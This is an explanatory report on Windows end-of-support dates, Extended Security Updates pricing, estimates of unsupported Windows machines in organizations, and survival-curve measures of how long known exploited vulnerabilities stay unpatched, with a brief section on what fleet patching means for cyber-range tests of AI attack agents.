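# End-of-life operating systems and patch latency in enterprise networks, and what they mean for tests of AI attackers

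## What do "end of support", "patch latency" and "known exploited vulnerability" mean?

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Any system as large as Windows contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which let an attacker do something the owner never allowed, such as run a program or read another user's files. The vendor repairs a vulnerability by issuing a patch, which the owner of each machine then has to install. An organization has to install patches across its fleet, meaning all the computers it runs, including desktops, servers and network devices such as firewalls. A large fleet contains machines bought in different years for different jobs, so they run different operating system versions and have different patches installed.

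A machine can be in one of three states with respect to known vulnerabilities. It may be unsupported, which means the vendor no longer issues fixes for its version, and a newly discovered flaw will stay open until the owner replaces the operating system or the machine. It may be supported but missing a fix that already exists. Or it may be fully patched, with every fix the vendor has released. An attacker can still break into a fully patched machine through a stolen password, a careless setting or a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about.

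An attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw in much the same way whether the patch was never installed or never written, but the defender's work differs. Installing a patch may take one overnight restart, while moving off an unsupported version can require new hardware and months of testing old applications.

### When support ends

Microsoft ends support under two policies. Windows Server and the long-term editions of Windows 10 fall under the *Fixed Lifecycle Policy*, which provides at least five years of mainstream support, with security fixes, other fixes and the chance to request design changes. Some products then enter extended support, during which the free security fixes continue but most other work stops. Microsoft (2020) defines end of support as the end of that extended phase, so these products still get security fixes after mainstream support ends. Windows Server 2022, for example,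 left mainstream support on October 13, 2026, but according to Microsoft's *60-Day Reminder* (2026) it will receive free monthly security updates through October 14, 2031.

Windows 11 comes under the Modern Policy, in which the product stays in support while its individual versions expire, which Microsoft calls "end of servicing". Support for version 23H2 (named for the second half of 2023) began on October 31, 2023, and ends on November 10, 2026 for the Enterprise and Education editions, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11 Enterprise and Education*. Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* (August 12, 2026) advises owners to update to version 25H2, which is supported until October 2028. A company PC still on 23H2 in December 2026 is unsupported, even though Windows 11 as a product is still supported. Because the effect on the machine is the same under either policy, this report uses "end of support"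 or "end of life" in both cases to mean the date after which a vendor stops issuing free security fixes for a product version.

The end-of-support date that affected most machines was October 14, 2025. Microsoft's *Windows 10 has reached end of support* (2025) lists that month's update as the last for the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of version 22H2, the final general release of Windows 10. Some Windows 10 machines still receive free fixes because they run a long-term servicing edition.

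Microsoft's *Windows Enterprise LTSC* describes the Windows editions on the Long-Term Servicing Channel (LTSC), formerly called the Long-Term Servicing Branch (LTSB). A machine on this channel gets monthly security and quality fixes but no new features, and a new release appears only every several years. Microsoft recommends it for devices that do one important job, such as MRI scanners, industrial process controllers and air traffic control devices, and advises against putting it on most of an organization's PCs. The maker of such a device develops, tests and certifies it as a whole, so a change to its operating system can mean repeating that work.

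Long-term editions of Windows also lose support, and their names don't show when. Microsoft's *Windows 10 2016 LTSB* lists a start date in August 2016 and an end of extended support on October 13, 2026. LTSC 2019 is supported longer than the newer LTSC 2021. Its support ends on January 9, 2029, according to BornCity's list of dates from Microsoft's announcements, while Microsoft's *Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021* gives an end date of January 12, 2027, with no extended phase. The date also depends on the edition. Microsoft's *Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021*, which covers the variant that manufacturers build into their own devices, lists extended support until January 13, 2032. Windows 11 dates also differ by edition, but by less. Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* of July 15, 2026 gives October 13, 2026 as the end of updates for version 24H2 in the Home and Pro editions, and a date one year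 later for Enterprise and Education.

An inventory that records only "Windows 10" groups machines that will get no more fixes with machines that will get free ones for another five years. Calculating the unsupported share of a fleet requires knowing each machine's version and edition, and whether its owner has paid for further fixes.

### Paying for fixes after the end

Extended Security Updates (ESU) is a Microsoft program that supplies security fixes for up to three years after end of support. Microsoft calls it a "last resort option". It covers only flaws that the company's security team rates critical or important, and it does not include new features or general technical support. Organizations buy it by the year, and a Windows 10 PC must run version 22H2 to qualify.

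Leznek (2024), in *When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates*, announced a business price of $61 per device for the first year, or $45 for customers who manage updates with Intune or Autopatch, two of Microsoft's cloud services. The price then doubles each year. Petri (2024), a trade news site, listed the full prices as $61, $122 and $244, which makes $427 per PC for all three years, or $4.27 million for 10,000 PCs. Customers who join late must also pay for the earlier years. The second year has now begun, at the $122 that ServerNews' *ESU на носу* (2026) reported in October, so a business enrolling its first PC in December 2026 owes $183 for it. Schools pay prices starting at $1 per device, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 LTSC 2021 ESUs*. Windows 10 virtual machines in Microsoft's own cloud get the fixes at no extra charge.

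That last concession does not apply to newer programs. Microsoft's (2026) pricing rules set the same list price inside and outside the company's cloud for any ESU program launched from April 1, 2026. The program for LTSB 2016 is one of these, since it went on sale that day (Microsoft, *Extended Security Updates (ESU) available for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016*, 2026). Microsoft first announced the usual prices of $61 and $45 for it, doubling each year, but the April update of the same post, *Plan for Windows Server 2016 and Windows 10 2016 LTSB end* (Agrawal, 2026), refers buyers to the price list or a reseller instead.

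Windows Server 2016 is the next large product to reach end of support. Microsoft's *Planning ahead for Windows Server 2016 end of support* gives the date as January 12, 2027, and offers ESU through Azure Arc, a service that lets a company manage its own servers from Microsoft's cloud. ESU coverage lasts through January 2030, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Makes Azure Arc-Enabled ESUs for Windows Server 2016 Generally Available*. Support for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 also ends on January 12, 2027, and Microsoft's *Plan for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 end of support* (2026) opened ESU sales for it on September 1. Paid coverage for Windows Server 2012 has ended. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists October 13, 2026, as the end of its third ESU year.

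Microsoft's separate program for consumers, *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, runs to October 12, 2027. Enrollment is free for people who sync their PC settings to a Microsoft account; others can pay $30 or redeem 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points. Many articles still give the original end date of October 2026, but Microsoft added a second year in June 2026 by editing its support page, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* reported. The extension did not change the business program, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*. Companies cannot use the consumer program for their office PCs because Microsoft bars commercial use and does not offer enrollment to machines on an Active Directory domain, the system most organizations use to manage their Windows accounts and computers.

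| Windows version | Free security fixes end | ESU ends |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2012 and 2012 R2 | October 2023 | October 13, 2026 |
| Windows 10 22H2 | October 14, 2025 | October 2028 (business); October 12, 2027 (consumer) |
| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016 | October 13, 2026 | October 2029 |
| Windows 11 23H2 Enterprise and Education | November 10, 2026 | – |
| Windows Server 2016 | January 12, 2027 | January 2030 |
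| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 | January 12, 2027 | January 2030 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2019 | January 9, 2029 | – |
| Windows Server 2022 | October 14, 2031 | – |

An enrolled PC that installs its updates each month is past end of support, yet to an attacker it looks much like a supported one. What happened on September 8, 2026 illustrates the difference that enrollment makes. Microsoft released 966 fixes that day, its largest monthly batch ever, and two of them closed flaws that attackers were already using. Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, pointed out that whether a Windows 10 PC received any of them depended on its enrollment in ESU. (Machines on the long-term editions still in support are an exception.)

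### One vulnerability, from discovery to verification

One of those two flaws, CVE-2026-85880, is in Advanced Local Procedure Call, the part of Windows that passes messages between programs on the same machine. A CVE is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability.

The first stage is discovery, often by a researcher who reports the flaw privately, giving the vendor some weeks or months to prepare a fix. In this case attackers knew about the flaw first, and nobody else can be sure for how long. Disclosure is when the public learns that the flaw exists. The patch may come later, but Microsoft usually publishes both together on the second Tuesday of the month, as it did here.

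Each organization is then responsible for finding and patching the flaw on its own machines. Suppose a company's vulnerability scanner, a tool that compares the software on each machine with a list of known flaws, next runs on Friday, September 11. It finds the unpatched flaw on a laptop and records a vulnerability instance, which means one CVE on one machine. The IT team tries the update on a few computers to see whether it breaks anything and approves it on September 18. The laptop installs the update and restarts on September 24. Removing a vulnerability from a machine, usually by installing a patch, is called remediation. The next scan, on September 28, verifies that the flaw is gone.

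Patch latency is the time from a stated starting event to remediation, and the figure depends heavily on which event is chosen. The company's laptop took 16 days counting from the patch's release, 13 from the scanner's detection, and 6 from the team's approval. Many tools record a repair only at the next scan, which would add four days to each figure. An organization that scans rarely can appear fast when latency is counted from detection. If the scanner had first run on September 22, latency from detection would have been two days, but the attackers would have had the same opportunity.

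Counts of vulnerability instances can also be confusing. Windows updates are cumulative, so a single installation can close a hundred instances on a machine, and a neglected laptop can add a hundred to the backlog. Averages can mislead too. Suppose ten machines have the same flaw, eight get the patch after ten days, and two never get it. The mean time to remediation is ten days, because it is calculated only over the closed instances and leaves out the two machines an attacker could still target. A survival curve, which shows the share of vulnerability instances still open a given number of days after a starting event, would include those machines and stay at 20 percent from day 10 onward.

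If no patch exists, or if installing one would stop a production line, the owner may use a compensating control, which is a measure such as network isolation that blocks an attack without removing the vulnerability. A scanner that checks version numbers will still report that instance of the vulnerability as open, even if no attacker can reach the machine.

### Zero-days, n-days and evidence of attack

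Until September 8, CVE-2026-85880 was a zero-day, a vulnerability exploited before a fix is available. On that date it became an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a fix, but machines without the fix remained vulnerable. Time to exploit is the number of days from disclosure or patch to the first known exploitation, and it is negative here because exploitation came first. For most n-days that attackers ever use, the decisive event is the release of a public exploit, which is working attack code or a proof of concept that anyone can obtain.

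Patching in ordinary fleets also affects what AI attackers can do. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and act on the results, may download a public exploit as easily as a person can, but the exploit works only if the agent reaches a machine where that flaw is still open. Researchers often test such agents on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing human or AI attackers, and whoever builds the range decides how many open flaws it contains. Patching every machine removes the publicly known flaws (n-days) and leaves the agent to rely on weak passwords, bad configuration or vulnerabilities it discovers itself.

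Defenders can rarely patch every vulnerability at once, so they use scores to help decide which to patch first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. Most organizations use the CVSS base score, which doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days, and the estimate changes daily.

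The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists vulnerabilities for which there is evidence of real attacks, and sets federal agencies deadlines for dealing with them. CISA added CVE-2026-85880 on the day the patch came out, but it can list an older flaw years after the patch. Patch latency measured in days since KEV listing can therefore leave out a long period when the fix was already available. A listing doesn't show how many attacks there have been, and the code used in them may never have become public.

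## How many Windows machines in organizations run an unsupported version?

In July 2026, about one PC in six inside organizations still ran Windows 10, and nearly one Windows machine in five ran some version past its end of support. Both figures come from an inventory software company and cover only its customers' machines. They include PCs that still get fixes through Extended Security Updates (ESU) or because they run a long-term edition. The share that got no fixes was probably between 5% and 16%, and most of that range comes from a disagreement over one number.

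### What each count measures

Microsoft doesn't publish how many PCs run each version of Windows, so outsiders have to estimate from a sample. The most direct source is inventory software, which organizations use to list the hardware and software on their networks. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) uses data from customers of Lansweeper, which sells such software, covering millions of devices at tens of thousands of sites. Windows 10 was on 16.9% of Windows desktops and laptops, and Windows 11 was on 78.8%. An organization that buys inventory software probably looks after its computers better than one that keeps no list, so the true Windows 10 share could well be higher.

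Action1 sells software that installs patches. *Windows 10 End of Life* (Moody, 2025) counted all active machines on Action1's platform in the United States, the European Union and Australia every month from October 2024 to October 2025. Windows 11's share rose from 46% to 74%, which left 26% of machines on Windows 10 in the month support ended. Lansweeper's figure for Windows 10 at that time was in the low to mid-40s. Both companies counted installed machines, so the gap of 15 points or more must come mainly from differences between their customers. Action1's customers have chosen a tool for automatic patching, and the first 200 machines are free, which may attract smaller firms.

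A third company, ControlUp, analyzed more than one million business devices shortly before the deadline and found that half had not yet moved to Windows 11, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Windows 10 business devices haven't been updated to Windows 11*. That share could change a lot with the regional mix of the devices, since 70% of those in Europe had upgraded but only 43% of those in the Americas.

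StatCounter measures each Windows version's share of visits from Windows desktops to the websites that run its counter, of which there are more than a million, as ServerNews noted. It mixes home PCs with office PCs, counts a heavily used PC many times, and misses a PC that controls a lathe and never opens a browser. In September 2026 Windows 10 had 27.8% of this traffic worldwide and 21.1% in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch trade article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026). In May 2026 HP's chief financial officer told investors that roughly 30% of the installed base was still on Windows 10 (Windows Latest, 2026), which is close to StatCounter's worldwide figure. Home users probably explain much of the gap between these figures and Lansweeper's 16.9%, since they can get a further year or two of fixes for free and have less reason to leave Windows 10.

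To estimate a worldwide number of machines, someone has to combine these methods. Nexthink's *Windows 10 custom support costs estimated to be in excess of $7bn* (2025) started from 1.4 billion Windows devices, estimated that organizations use about 30% of them, and applied a 43% market share for Windows 10:

1.4 billion × 0.30 × 0.43 ≈ 181 million

The number of Windows 10 devices among Nexthink's customers fell by a third between May 19 and August 1, 2025. The company assumed it would fall by another third by October 14 and projected that 121 million machines would remain at the end of support. The weak point in this projection is the 43% share for Windows 10, which covers home PCs as well as those in organizations. The 30% share of PCs owned by organizations is Nexthink's own estimate. Replacing the 43% with Lansweeper's 16.9% gives about 71 million machines in organizations in July 2026,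 or 81 million if the calculation starts from the 1.6 billion active PCs that Microsoft reports. Both figures are rough. If organizations own 20% of all PCs instead of 30%, the 71 million becomes 47 million.

| Data | What it counts | Date | Windows 10 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlUp, via TechRadar | Over one million business devices | Before October 2025 | About 50% |
| Action1, via Moody | Customers' active machines in the US, EU and Australia | October 2025 | 26% |
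| HP, via Windows Latest | HP's installed base | May 2026 | About 30% |
| Lansweeper, via Libeer | Customers' Windows clients | July 2026 | 16.9% |
| StatCounter, via *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* | Windows desktop web traffic, homes included | September 2026 | 27.8% |

The newest inventory figure is five months old. Lansweeper put Windows 10's share at about 18.6% in June and 16.9% in July. At that pace, it would be a little over 8% by December, but StatCounter's series has hardly moved since February, which suggests a slower decline.

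### StatCounter's jump in early 2026

StatCounter's shares are based on web traffic and probably don't track the number of machines closely. Its share for Windows 11 rose from 50.73% in December 2025 to 62.41% in January and 72.57% in February, according to Neowin's *Statcounter reports massive Windows 11 market share increase* (2026). If the share of machines had risen by the same amount, nearly 22 points, some 300 million PCs would have changed version in two months. Windows 11 had only recently passed one billion users, more than four years after its release. The steepest drop for Windows 10 in Action1's data was ten points in three months, during the final summer before the deadline, and nothing comparable was pushing people to upgrade in January 2026.

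Part of the rise probably corrected an earlier error. StatCounter had put Windows 11 at 55.2% in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone* (2025). If the lower December figure were right, about 60 million PCs would have gone back to an older version just after Windows 10 lost support. Neowin also mentioned a recent spike in StatCounter's share for Windows 7, which StatCounter later corrected. Shares add up to 100%, so an inflated figure for one version lowers the others until it is corrected. Windows 11 gained 17 points in the four months from October, or a little over four points a month. Windows 10 was losing roughly three points a month in Lansweeper's inventory between October and June. Real migration could therefore explain most of the rise since October, but not why so much of it appeared in two months.

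Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026) argued that the jump was real and a statistical anomaly "far less likely", because the gain was similar across continents, while earlier distortions had appeared in particular regions. But a change in how StatCounter identifies Windows versions or filters traffic would also affect every continent at once, and real migration can be uneven, as the gap between Europe and the Americas in ControlUp's data shows.

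Smaller movements in the series mean little. For February alone, Neowin reported 72.57%, while Windows Report and Windows Central's *Windows 11 market share jumped double-digits two months in a row* (2026) gave 72.78%. The share fell to 68.93% by July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026), and rose to about 71.5% by September.

### Unsupported now, and unsupported soon

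Lansweeper's inventory is the best source on organizations because it is the newest and breaks devices down by industry and company size. The right-hand column below shows the share of each group's Windows 10 devices that don't meet Windows 11's hardware requirements.

| Group | Clients on Windows 10, July 2026 | Of those, hardware can't run Windows 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | 23.0% | 1.1% |
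| Consumer and retail | 22.7% | 7.8% |
| Manufacturing | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| Transport and logistics | about 11–12% | 6.1% |
| Small and medium businesses | 21.4% | – |
| Enterprises | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| All | 16.9% | 2.8% |

Small companies are behind large ones in this dataset. ControlUp found the reverse a year earlier, when organizations with more than 10,000 Windows devices had completed only 42% of their migrations. Both findings can be right, because a large organization may spend a long time testing and then move thousands of PCs within a few months, while a small one replaces a PC when it breaks. Healthcare had a high share of Windows 10 in both datasets.

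Libeer put the share of Windows devices on an end-of-life version at 18.7%, with 16.9% on Windows 10 and 1.8% on Windows 7, Windows 8.1 or Windows XP. Including devices whose operating system would lose support within the next six months raised the share to 40.9%. Libeer linked the increase to the end of the consumer ESU program on October 12, 2027.

That explanation can't be right, because the 18.7% already includes every Windows 10 PC, so the end of ESU could not add any of them again. The extra 22.2 points have to come from other versions. The consumer program also runs until October 2027, nine months after the six-month period that began in mid-July 2026 ends, and organizations can't use it for their office PCs.

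Expiring releases of Windows 11 are a much better explanation. During the window, support ended for the Home and Pro editions of version 24H2 and for the Enterprise and Education editions of version 23H2. Windows 11 was on 78.8% of the clients, so these two groups would need to make up about 28% of the Windows 11 machines to account for all 22.2 points. That is plausible for releases one and two years behind the current one.

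The end of support for Windows Server 2016 also falls within this period, but it could explain only a small part of the increase. If servers were a tenth of all Windows devices in the inventory and a fifth of those servers ran Server 2016, they would add two percentage points, or nothing if Lansweeper left servers out of this count. Libeer did not publish a breakdown by version, so the Windows 11 explanation is an inference. If it is correct, most of the machines behind the rise from 18.7% to 40.9% needed only a free update to a newer release of Windows 11, which is much less work than moving off Windows 10.

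In 2023, before support for Windows Server 2012 ended that October, Lansweeper counted 1.3 million Windows Server installations in more than 35,000 organizations. Only 6.72% were unsupported, but another 20.94% ran Server 2012. If none of those had moved by the deadline, the unsupported share would have jumped from about 7% to 28%. Any that remain have had no fixes, even paid ones, since October 2026. Server 2016 now has five weeks of support left. It has received only security fixes since January 2022, according to Techzine's *Support for Windows Server 2016 is coming to an end*, so its owners have had almost five years of notice.

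### Machines that still get fixes

Since PCs with ESU still get fixes, the share that matters to an attacker is the unpatchable share, meaning machines for which no new fixes arrive:

unpatchable share = unsupported share × (1 − ESU coverage)

ESU coverage here is the fraction of unsupported machines that receive the paid or free extra fixes. If half of them did, the 18.7% would fall to about 9.4%. A slightly better calculation treats the 1.8 points for Windows 7, 8.1 and XP separately, because those versions are too old for ESU. Coverage then applies only to Windows 10:

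| Windows 10 machines with ESU | Windows 10 without fixes | Plus older versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| 14% | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| 25% | 12.7% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| 75% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 83% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.8% |

The 14% and 83% rows come from two readings of the same number. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* reports that Lansweeper found only about 14% of Windows 10 devices had received ESU patches by mid-2026. Windows Latest read the 14% as a share of all PCs. Windows 10 ran on 17% of all PCs, so this reading would mean that ESU covered 14 of those 17 points, or about 83% of Windows 10 machines. Libeer's article does not contain the 14% figure.

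The first reading looks more likely. Windows Latest concluded that roughly 2% of PCs were running without ESU, but subtracting 14% from 17% gives 3%. Multiplying the two percentages does give about 2%, which would be the share of PCs *with* ESU, so the article may have swapped the two groups.

Lansweeper's comments, however, suggest higher coverage. According to ServerNews, the company said that for most of the remaining machines, ESU is cheaper or simpler than replacing the hardware. That explanation would be surprising if six in seven owners weren't paying for ESU. Lansweeper also expected a small burst of migration when the price of ESU doubled in October, so coverage may have changed since the summer.

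The share of machines that can't be patched is lower still, because Lansweeper's 16.9% appears to include long-term editions of Windows 10, some of which are still supported. If one in ten Windows 10 machines ran a supported long-term edition, machines making up 1.7 points of the 16.9% would still get free fixes. That correction will shrink in January 2027, when LTSC 2021 loses support.

### What 1,903 open CVEs per device can show

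Libeer reported an average of 1,903 open CVEs on a Windows 10 device and 652 on a Windows 11 device, a ratio of 2.9. The difference may not be due entirely to running an unsupported system, because the comparison is between different machines with different owners. An organization that hasn't replaced Windows 10 may also have neglected its browsers and PDF readers. The Windows 11 average shows that many vulnerabilities stay open on supported machines too.

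The timing is another reason to doubt that missing fixes explain the whole gap. Windows 10 had been out of support for nine months when the article appeared, so missing fixes would have had to add about 139 CVEs a month. Microsoft's October 2025 batch contained 173 fixes, according to Moody, and some of those were for other products. The batches grew a great deal during 2026, so this is possible, but some of the gap probably existed before support ended.

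A few badly outdated machines can also raise an average. A PC switched on after two years in a cupboard may have several thousand open CVEs.

The CVE counts help with the dispute over how many Windows 10 machines have ESU. If those that have it average 652 open CVEs, as Windows 11 machines do, then at 14% coverage the other Windows 10 machines would have to average about 2,100 to produce the overall 1,903. At 83% coverage, they would have to average about 7,900, twelve times the Windows 11 average. The second figure is hard to believe, though this test fails if Lansweeper's scanner doesn't recognize ESU fixes or if the covered machines run many old applications.

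The vulnerabilities that matter most to an attacker are those that someone has already exploited. These made up 2.4% of the open CVEs on Windows 10 devices, which Libeer put at roughly 1.7 times the rate on Windows 11. That works out to about 46 per Windows 10 device and 9 per Windows 11 device, a larger gap than the one in the headline. Libeer attributed part of the difference to patch-diffing. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows 11, an attacker can compare the files before and after the update to find what changed, then look for the same flaw in Windows 10, where an unenrolled machine will never get the fix. An average per device can't show how often attackers use this method. The figure of 46 also overstates the number of ways into a machine, because some flaws work only for someone who already has an account on it.

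### Why the machines stay

Incompatible hardware, the best-known reason for staying on Windows 10, now explains very little of its remaining use in organizations. Windows 11 requires security features that many older PCs lack, but only 2.8% of the remaining Windows 10 devices in Lansweeper's data fail the requirements.

The figures for healthcare are hard to reconcile. ControlUp reported before the deadline that 19% of some healthcare devices would need replacing before an upgrade, while Lansweeper's figure for July 2026 is 1.1% of the sector's remaining Windows 10 machines. Organizations usually upgrade the easy machines first, which should raise the incompatible share of those that remain. Hospitals may have bought many new PCs between the two reports, or the two companies may have had very different customers. In Lansweeper's data, no mix of enterprises and small businesses produces both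 the overall 16.9% and the overall 2.8%, so the sample presumably includes devices that belong to neither group.

Certified equipment is a more important reason. A hospital's lab instrument, a shop's cash register or a factory's packaging line may have a PC inside or beside it, and the equipment's maker approves the software that PC runs. If the maker hasn't certified Windows 11, an owner who upgrades anyway risks losing support for all of the equipment. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* noted that many of these suppliers have no Windows 11 certification or charge heavily for it. These PCs can pass Microsoft's hardware check, which is one reason the 2.8% understates how many machines are hard to upgrade.

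Running unsupported Windows is normal in factories. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, robots and conveyor belts. Libeer cited a 2026 survey of European industrial operators by TXOne, which sells security products for these systems. Six in ten organizations said that old versions of Windows made up at least half of their OT environment, and 43% said they had suffered a security incident on those systems in the past year. The survey relied on managers' answers rather than a scan, and its "legacy Windows" category may include versions that still get fixes. Even so, the results suggest a far higher share than the 18% for manufacturing in Lansweeper's data, which probably includes many ordinary office PCs.

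The remaining reasons have more to do with money and attention. Someone has to test each old application on the new system, and in many firms nobody has scheduled the work. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* reported that average PC prices were rising by more than 18% in 2026 because of a memory shortage. But it also calculated that a company with 100 workplaces and 25 leftover Windows 10 PCs would pay over €14,000 extra for two years of delay, and would still have to replace the PCs afterward.

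Regulators and insurers push companies to replace unsupported systems. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS 4.0, requires vendor support for every system that handles card data, according to Libeer, and insurers now routinely ask whether a company runs unsupported operating systems. Yet consumer and retail companies, many of which take card payments, have nearly the highest share of Windows 10 of any sector. Some of those PCs may have ESU or a long-term edition, and others may be separate from the payment system.

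Owners who can't upgrade often rely on isolation as a compensating control, which works only if the isolation is real. According to *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10*, owners most often insist that a PC isn't connected to the internet when it is beside a cash register or treatment room, but these PCs quite often are connected.

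## How long do organizations take to fix vulnerabilities known to be exploited?

In the year to October 2025, organizations fixed half of their instances of vulnerabilities known to be exploited within about two and a half weeks of CISA listing the flaw. Of these instances, 35% were still open after four weeks and 9% after a year. These figures come from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), which analyzes about a billion records from customers of the company's vulnerability scanner. It also gives a median time to remediation of only 9 days, which is consistent with the longer time above because it counts only completed repairs.

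### Keeping open cases in the count

Most security teams report the mean time to remediate, which covers only closed tickets and so can rise when the network gets safer. Suppose a team closes 90 tickets a month at ten days each, and one month it also finds and patches ten forgotten servers that had gone unpatched for 700 days. Its average for that month rises from 10 days to 79.

A survival curve avoids this problem because it includes instances that are still open. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

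If S(t) is the share of instances still open on day t, the area under the curve of S(t) equals the average number of days an instance was open. An instance that stays open for 40 days adds to the open share on 40 different days. Adding up the daily shares therefore gives the total number of open days divided by the number of instances:

mean exposure in the first year ≈ S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(363)

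Qualys uses the same area without dividing by the number of machines and calls it "Risk Mass", measured in exposure-days. Its main example is Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool that let a Word document run an attacker's code. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines. They accumulated roughly 6,200 exposure-days in the first 23 days after disclosure and 14,600 after that, for a total of 52 days per machine. About 70% of the exposure came after day 23, by which time more than half of the machines had the fix.

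Some instances are still open when researchers stop observing them, usually because data collection ends. The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which drops such an instance from the calculation on the day observation stops. Without this correction, the later part of a survival curve can be too high or too low.

### Four years of KEV data

Qualys has 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organizations. Each record tracks one instance of a KEV-listed CVE. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools data from almost a hundred contributors, drew on this dataset. Years run from November through October, so "2025" below means November 2024 through October 2025. Day 0 is the day CISA added the CVE to the KEV catalog. The last column is the area under each curve.

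| Year | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 | Exposure-days per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75.7% | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 25.8% | 18.0% | 107 |
| 2023 | 91.6% | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% | 65 |
| 2024 | 80.4% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 51 |
| 2025 | 85.8% | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% | 70 |

The curves start below 100% because some owners installed the patch before or on the day CISA listed the flaw. In 2025, 85.8% of instances (452.4 million of 527.3 million) were still open at the end of day 0. The first year is a poor baseline because CISA launched the catalog that November and organizations were still learning to use it.

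The area for 2025 takes five steps. Each one multiplies the average of two neighboring shares by the number of days between them:

| Period | Average share open | Days | Exposure-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 7 | 77.0% | 7 | 5.4 |
| Day 7 to 28 | 51.6% | 21 | 10.8 |
| Day 28 to 91 | 27.8% | 63 | 17.5 |
| Day 91 to 182 | 17.0% | 91 | 15.5 |
| Day 182 to 364 | 11.2% | 182 | 20.4 |
| Total | | 364 | 69.6 |

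An average instance was therefore open for about 70 days of its first year on the list, and 77% of that exposure came after day 28. (Drawing straight lines between the data points slightly overstates the total; smooth curves give 68 days.) Halving the share of instances still open during the first four weeks would cut average exposure by 8 days, while halving it for the rest of the year would cut it by 27. A day of exposure may be more dangerous early on, if attackers concentrate on new flaws, but most dashboards barely show the late days.

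The share of instances still open rose at every point in the table in 2025, but a manager looking only at the average for closed instances would have concluded that repairs got faster. That average, counted from detection, fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. It fell partly because a slow repair enters the average only when it finishes, and repairs from the most recent year have had the least time to finish. The same effect accounts for part of the longer decline from 79.5 days in 2022.

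The end of the 2025 curve is less certain than the rest. Qualys counted 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million still open when observation ended, a drop of about 0.2 million. In the 2024 data, the count fell from 15.1 million to 10.7 million between the same two points. The 2025 drop is probably smaller because observation stopped too early to record most later closures. The percentages use all 527.3 million instances as the denominator, so an instance last seen open on day 200 apparently counts as open on day 364.

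Qualys concludes that about 47 million instances have stopped moving toward a fix, because the open share fell by only 0.7 points between day 280 and day 364, from 9.7% to 9.0%. The curve may look flat partly because the data end there. This has little effect on the area under the curve. If the true share at day 364 were 6%, the area would be 67 exposure-days instead of 70.

Qualys also left out records marked as ignored, disabled or deleted. A team that can't patch a machine may accept the risk and mark the finding as ignored, which removes it from the data while the machine stays vulnerable. This would make the curve too optimistic by an unknown amount.

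The main body of the publication has a second curve for 2025, with 63.0% of instances open after a week and only 11.9% after 90 days. This curve seems to cover only instances that eventually closed. Removing the 47.1 million instances still open from the first dataset gives similar figures, 65% at day 7 and 13% at day 91. Qualys warns that the two sets of figures "may differ slightly" because the second uses calendar years, but a two-month shift is unlikely to cut the day-90 share nearly in half.

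### Nine days, 13 days, 43 days and 26 percent

Articles about patching in 2025 quote four numbers that seem to contradict each other. They count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Starting event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Median for closed instances | Detection by the scanner |
| 13 days | Median for closed instances | CISA's listing |
| 43 days | Median for an organization to patch one CVE fully | Detection |
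| 26% | Share of KEV vulnerabilities that organizations fully remediated | – |

The first two figures are from Qualys. The last two are from Verizon, and both worsened from a year earlier, when the median time to full resolution was 32 days and the share fully remediated was 38%. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) quotes the full Verizon report as counting the 43 days from detection, and reports a sample of more than 13,000 organizations.

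An organization has fully patched a CVE only when every affected machine has the fix. If nine of ten laptops get a patch on day 9 and the last gets it on day 43 because its user was on leave, the median time to patch a laptop is 9 days, but full patching takes 43.

The same reasoning explains how organizations could close 91.1% of instances but completely fix only 26% of vulnerabilities. If each machine independently had a 91.1% chance of getting the fix, the chance that all 14 machines in a small office got it would be 0.911¹⁴, or 27%. Real failures cluster on the same neglected machines, so a fleet would have to be larger to produce the same result. The two companies also used different samples and cut-off dates, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

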